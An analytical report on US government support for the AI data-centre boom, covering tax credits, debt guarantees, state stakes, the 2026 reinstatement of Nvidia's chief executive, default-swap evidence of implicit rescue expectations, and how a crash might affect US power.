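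The government has also offered land and faster permits. In July 2025 the Energy Department named four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, as suitable for data centres. The same month Trump ordered quicker environmental reviews for large projects. These measures cost taxpayers little but can be valuable to a builder. A company with $10 billion tied up in an unfinished data centre loses $500 million in returns if a permit takes six months longer, which is more than the maximum value of any of the four Pentagon contracts.

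Adding the tax relief brings the total to about $25 billion, or 3.5 per cent of the four companies' spending. A federal loan covered about three-quarters of the cost of the Great Plains synthetic fuel project. Washington therefore has much less direct power to prolong the AI boom than it had over synthetic fuel, unless investors are acting on what they expect it to do later.

### OpenAI and the federal backstop

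On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted banks, private investors and perhaps the government to help finance its data centres. She spoke of a federal "backstop", or guarantee, that would make borrowing cheaper. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had muddied her point.

A government guarantee can save a borrower money even if the government never pays out. Suppose a lender charges 5 per cent when it is certain of repayment. If the borrower has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting each year, and the lender would then lose 60 per cent of its money, the lender has to charge about 8 per cent. On $100 billion of debt, a guarantee would save the borrower about $3 billion a year. Taxpayers would take on an expected loss of the same size, although in most years they would pay nothing.

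David Sacks, the White House adviser, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the United States had at least five major developers of advanced models, so if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had, however, discussed guarantees for building chip factories in the United States.

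In a letter to the White House on 27 October, OpenAI had already proposed extending a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and electrical equipment. If such a credit covered everything the four technology companies expect to spend in 2026, it would cost about $255 billion, ten times the support listed above. Unlike a guarantee, which costs the government money only if a project fails, a tax credit costs it money either way.

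Later that month Sacks cited a report that AI investment accounted for half of American economic growth. He wrote that a reversal "would risk recession" and that the country must not go backwards. This was consistent with his earlier statement, since a government can refuse to rescue a company and still try to keep an industry growing. But an investor could reasonably have concluded that officials would intervene in a crash.

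### The government as a shareholder

The Trump administration announced 49 investments in companies, worth $30.8 billion, between January 2025 and November 2026. *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) takes these figures from a Council on Foreign Relations tracker that covers all industries, including steel and rare earths. A White House spokesman described the purpose as "securing and reshoring America's critical supply chains", which is both a security and a commercial argument.

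Such a relationship can form quickly, as it did with Intel. In August 2025 Trump called on the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over alleged conflicts of interest involving China. He changed his mind after meeting Tan, and within weeks the government owned 10 per cent of the company.

Supporters of such deals can point out that taxpayers share in the profits if a company recovers, which they would not with a grant or a debt guarantee. Critics worry about how the government will act as an owner when a company should be shrinking. Irina Tsukerman, an analyst quoted by S&P Global, thought that light government involvement might give Intel stability, but that heavy interference could leave it "chained to obsolete projects". Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the government could have helped Intel without taking a large stake in a struggling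 company.

Proposals in 2026 for government stakes in AI companies raise the same issues with much larger sums. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's public offering, a 10 per cent stake would cost $150 billion, almost five times the value of all 49 investments. The government would be more likely to ask for shares in return for benefits such as contracts, permits or emergency loans than to buy them. It would then profit from companies it also regulates.

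The US government already faces that conflict with Nvidia, although it owns no stake in the company, because it now earns money from sales of chips that it believes strengthen a rival. In 2025 the administration let Nvidia sell some chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and it later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share.

### Eleven days at Nvidia

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 after admitting an extramarital affair. American officials suspect that a woman with whom he had a relationship, an executive at a Singapore company that used Nvidia chips, was working for Chinese intelligence. China denies it. Investigators were also looking into whether restricted chips had reached China.

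Nvidia's shares fell 13 per cent that day, and the company lost about $800 billion in market value that week, according to AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). In *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Peck (2026) attributes a wider market correction, meaning a fall of about 10 per cent from a recent high, to Huang's departure.

Huang offered to return, but the board said it did not intend to reinstate him. Trump, Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials then spent a weekend lobbying the directors. Trump was worried about the falling market and losing ground to China, particularly if a Chinese company hired Huang (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026, *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*). *Too big to fail* quotes one person familiar with the discussions as saying, "Jensen is too big to fail" (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt,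 2026).

The administration assured the board that Huang's return posed no national security risk. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the attorney general also confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. According to Osmonbekov, Trump told the Wall Street Journal that he had promised not to punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws if it rehired Huang.

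The board voted unanimously to reinstate him on Monday 23 November. Nvidia's shares opened 33 per cent higher at $165.57, still 31 per cent below their October peak. The company has roughly 24 billion shares, so the jump added about $1 trillion to its value. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 4.7 per cent that day.

The episode shows that the president was willing to intervene personally to protect the boom. But because investors had several other reasons to buy the shares, it does not show how much they would pay for a government guarantee. Many thought Nvidia was worth more with Huang in charge, and his return ended the uncertainty about who would run the company. The promise not to punish Nvidia also had value, but probably much less. If the company had faced a 20 per cent chance of a $10 billion penalty, removing that risk would have been worth $2 billion.

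The rise in other companies' shares is slightly better evidence, because Huang does not run them. If Nvidia made up 5 per cent of the S&P 500, its jump accounted for about a third of the index's rise, and the other companies gained about 3 per cent on average. Some of that gain may reflect relief that the government would act to stop a crash. But many of those companies sell to Nvidia or depend on its chips, and investors may have decided that the earlier fall had gone too far.

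Trump's motives are also unclear. Madhani and Rugaber report that Huang had donated to Trump's White House ballroom project, and that Trump held Nvidia investments worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. The White House says outside firms manage the president's portfolio without his involvement. A future president with no such ties might not do the same for another company.

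Officials used national security arguments both for and against keeping Huang. The suspected espionage and the diverted chips were reasons to exclude him, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called for a new chief executive from outside the company. Vance's circle thought keeping Huang was the best option for national security, according to Curi and colleagues. The economic argument seems to have decided the matter, with the race against China as a supporting reason.

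Nvidia has also accepted closer supervision. During Huang's absence, its board set up a committee on national security and export controls, and the company is adding a chief compliance officer. *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026) suggests that Nvidia, though still private, has become more "national", and that Chinese laboratories may find its chips harder to obtain. That depends on whether officials enforce the rules after telling the board they would not punish past violations.

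### Looking for a guarantee in the price of debt

A rescue would most directly protect lenders, so debt prices are a better indicator of an implicit guarantee than share prices. *The Debt-Fueled AI Build-Out May Already be Too Big to Fail* reports that some Wall Street investors and analysts expect a government backstop if the largest AI builders run short of funding. One fund manager compared AI to the interstate highways, which the American government largely paid for.

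A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's failure to repay. Its price depends on how likely a default is and how much lenders would lose. If lenders expect to lose 60 cents of each dollar, dividing the yearly price by 0.6 gives the implied chance of default. The figures below for Nvidia and Alphabet date from July 2026 and come from 龙's *英伟达CDS创纪录飙升，甲骨文遭降级* ("Nvidia default swaps jump by a record, Oracle downgraded"). The others date from October and come from Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026).

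| Company | Yearly cost of insuring $100 of debt | Implied chance of default each year |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $0.67 | 1.1% |
| Nvidia | $0.82 | 1.4% |
| Oracle | $2.88 | 4.8% |
| SoftBank | $4.24 | 7.1% |
| CoreWeave | more than $10 | about 17% or more |

The implied chances are probably too high, because sellers of this insurance want a profit for taking the risk. The implied chances also combine beliefs about how likely a company is to fail and how likely the government is to save it. The price of insurance on Oracle is equally consistent with a 4.8 per cent chance of failure and no prospect of rescue, or a 9.6 per cent chance of failure with the government stepping in in half of those cases.

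Measuring the guarantee therefore requires a separate estimate of how risky the company would be without help. Rating agencies make such estimates for some borrowers. In *The potential rating impact of a conservatorship exit* (2025), S&P Global Ratings gives an AA+ rating to the main debts of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies under government control. It would rate the companies b-, about 14 steps lower, on their own strength. The whole difference comes from S&P's view that federal support is "almost certain" if they need it.

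Ratings of AI companies show no obvious sign of such support. In the summer of 2026, S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, one step above junk, the grade for debt with a substantial risk of default. If S&P had thought a rescue almost certain, it would presumably have rated Oracle much higher. Alphabet has an AA+ rating, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*, but that reflects its own profits. S&P gives the United States government the same rating, so a federal guarantee could hardly improve Alphabet's.

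Nvidia is the most useful case because S&P reviewed it just after the White House intervened. On 25 November, two days after Huang's return, the agency warned that it was likely to cut Nvidia's AA rating, probably by one step, because the way the company was run had become riskier. The shares fell more than 7 per cent, as APA reported in *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026). S&P evidently did not think presidential support made up for the turmoil. But a company rated this highly is unlikely to need a rescue, so the case offers little evidence about weaker ones.

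The price of insuring Oracle's debt also rose during 2026, whereas growing confidence in a rescue would tend to lower it. Insuring $100 of the debt cost $1.44 at the start of the year, $2.15 in July and $2.88 in October. Investors may have expected some government help throughout, but their fears about the company grew faster than any such expectation.

CoreWeave owes nearly $50 billion, and its lenders are clearly worried about losing money. In October some of its bonds were selling for 77 cents on the dollar, according to Reuters. Investors most likely see a federal rescue as possible but far from certain, and less likely for a company that others could replace. A clearer test would compare default insurance prices immediately before and after Sacks ruled out a bailout, or around the weekend when Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

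Private companies may be providing the guarantees that the government refused. In July 2026 Nvidia was reportedly in talks to guarantee about $250 billion of financing for OpenAI, so that OpenAI could secure computing power from a huge data centre project in Ohio. Lenders confident of a federal rescue would have less need for Nvidia's guarantee. But such a deal could also make OpenAI's failure a problem for the government. If OpenAI could not pay, Nvidia would owe OpenAI's lenders, and officials who had called Nvidia's chief executive too big to fail might find it hard to let Nvidia collapse.

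### The arguments over a rescue

Supporters of a rescue fear that a collapse in AI shares would cause a recession. American households, especially rich ones, have spent more as their shares have risen. West estimates that a $1 trillion loss in share values cuts consumer spending by about $35 billion. At that rate, the $800 billion that Nvidia lost in a week would reduce spending by $28 billion, or less than 0.1 per cent of GDP, if the loss lasted. A 10 per cent fall in the whole American market, which is worth very roughly $70 trillion, would reduce spending by about $245 billion, or 0.8 per cent of GDP. The danger to the economy is therefore a general loss of confidence in AI rather than the fall of any single company.

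This is an argument for fighting a recession, but not necessarily for saving AI companies. The government could cut taxes or increase unemployment benefits, and the Federal Reserve could lower interest rates. These measures would help people who lose their jobs without protecting those who financed the data centres.

Opponents of a rescue include Senator Schiff and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. One reason to agree with them is that an expected rescue creates a soft budget constraint. Another is that AI companies differ from banks. A bank's failure may cut customers off from their money and cause runs on other banks, but a data centre can keep running under a new owner if its owner fails, as bankrupt telecoms networks did in 2002.

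Computers lose value faster than fibre, so a long dispute over who owns them would be more wasteful. An 18-month dispute would take up a quarter of the life of a server that lasts six years, and half the life of one that lasts three. Courts can avoid most of this waste by letting the equipment run while they settle the debts.

Sacks's argument that other companies would take a failed developer's place is fairly convincing for OpenAI, whose customers can switch to Anthropic or Google. It is weaker for Nvidia, because other chipmakers could not quickly replace its products. It would also fail if several developers ran out of money at the same time, because there might be no one able to buy their assets at a reasonable price.

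In that case the government could lend enough to keep essential services running while requiring the owners to take their losses first. It did something similar at Great Plains. The Pentagon could make the same arrangement for a model that its systems depended on. This would protect the armed forces without protecting investors, but officials would need to prepare before a crisis, while they still had time to decide which services were essential.

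### Would a crash weaken the United States?

Allison and Chatham House warn that a crash would damage American power and technological leadership. Their warnings are most convincing if the armed forces depend on companies that could not survive a crash. If Google or Microsoft could take over those companies' work, a crash would cause delay and expense, but the capability would remain.

The telecoms crash partly supports both sides. American firms such as Google and Amazon survived the downturn around 2000 and went on to dominate the Internet. But the makers of telephone equipment never fully recovered. Lucent merged with a French competitor in 2006, Canada's Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, and China's Huawei became the world's largest supplier. A country can therefore keep its lead in using a technology while losing much of its ability to make the equipment.

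Chinese companies have spent less than American ones, but that would not by itself help them do better in a crash, as some people expect. Suppose an American company has invested $100 billion and a Chinese one $25 billion, and each needs annual revenue equal to a third of its investment, or about $33 billion and $8 billion. If prices fall by half, and their revenues drop from $40 billion and $10 billion to $20 billion and $5 billion, both earn 40 per cent less than they need. The Chinese company's shortfall is smaller in dollars but the same relative to its investment. To do better, it would have to earn more from each dollar invested or have backers willing to wait.

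Chinese developers might well meet the first condition if the crash came because customers found that cheap models were good enough, as investors feared after DeepSeek and again after Kimi K3. If customers instead decided that AI was less useful than they had hoped, Chinese companies would lose sales too. If Chinese developers do train their models on the outputs of American ones, part of their cost advantage may also depend on American spending, and they would have less to copy when American progress slowed.

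A crash would also leave the United States with many surplus chips. American researchers and start-ups could rent them cheaply, as Internet companies once used the spare fibre, while Chinese laboratories would still be short of computing power. This advantage would depend on keeping the chips out of China, and it would last only a few years because the chips would age.

Export controls would therefore matter more after a crash, but they would also be harder to maintain. A 2025 War on the Rocks article on an AI market correction discusses the effects on these controls and on Taiwan. A chipmaker with unsold stock would press harder for permission to sell to China, and the government would collect a quarter of the revenue from each H200 sale it allowed. If people lost faith in AI altogether, the security case for keeping the chips from China would also look weaker. Officials who still expected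 AI to become militarily decisive would have to defend the controls against a struggling industry.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so it would lose orders and jobs in a crash. It might not become less important to Washington, though, because American phone makers and weapons manufacturers would still need its factories. A slump might even prolong American dependence on Taiwan if weak demand led chip companies to delay the new factories they are building in Arizona and elsewhere.

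Military demand could offset only a small part of the fall in spending. If the four technology companies cut their spending by a third, their suppliers would lose about $240 billion of orders a year. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, and even ten times that amount would replace less than 8 per cent of the lost orders. Replacing all of them would take about a quarter of a defence budget of $1 trillion. Defence contracts might keep a specialist such as Palantir or Scale AI in business and preserve a few research teams, but they could not support data centres built for hundreds of millions of civilian users.
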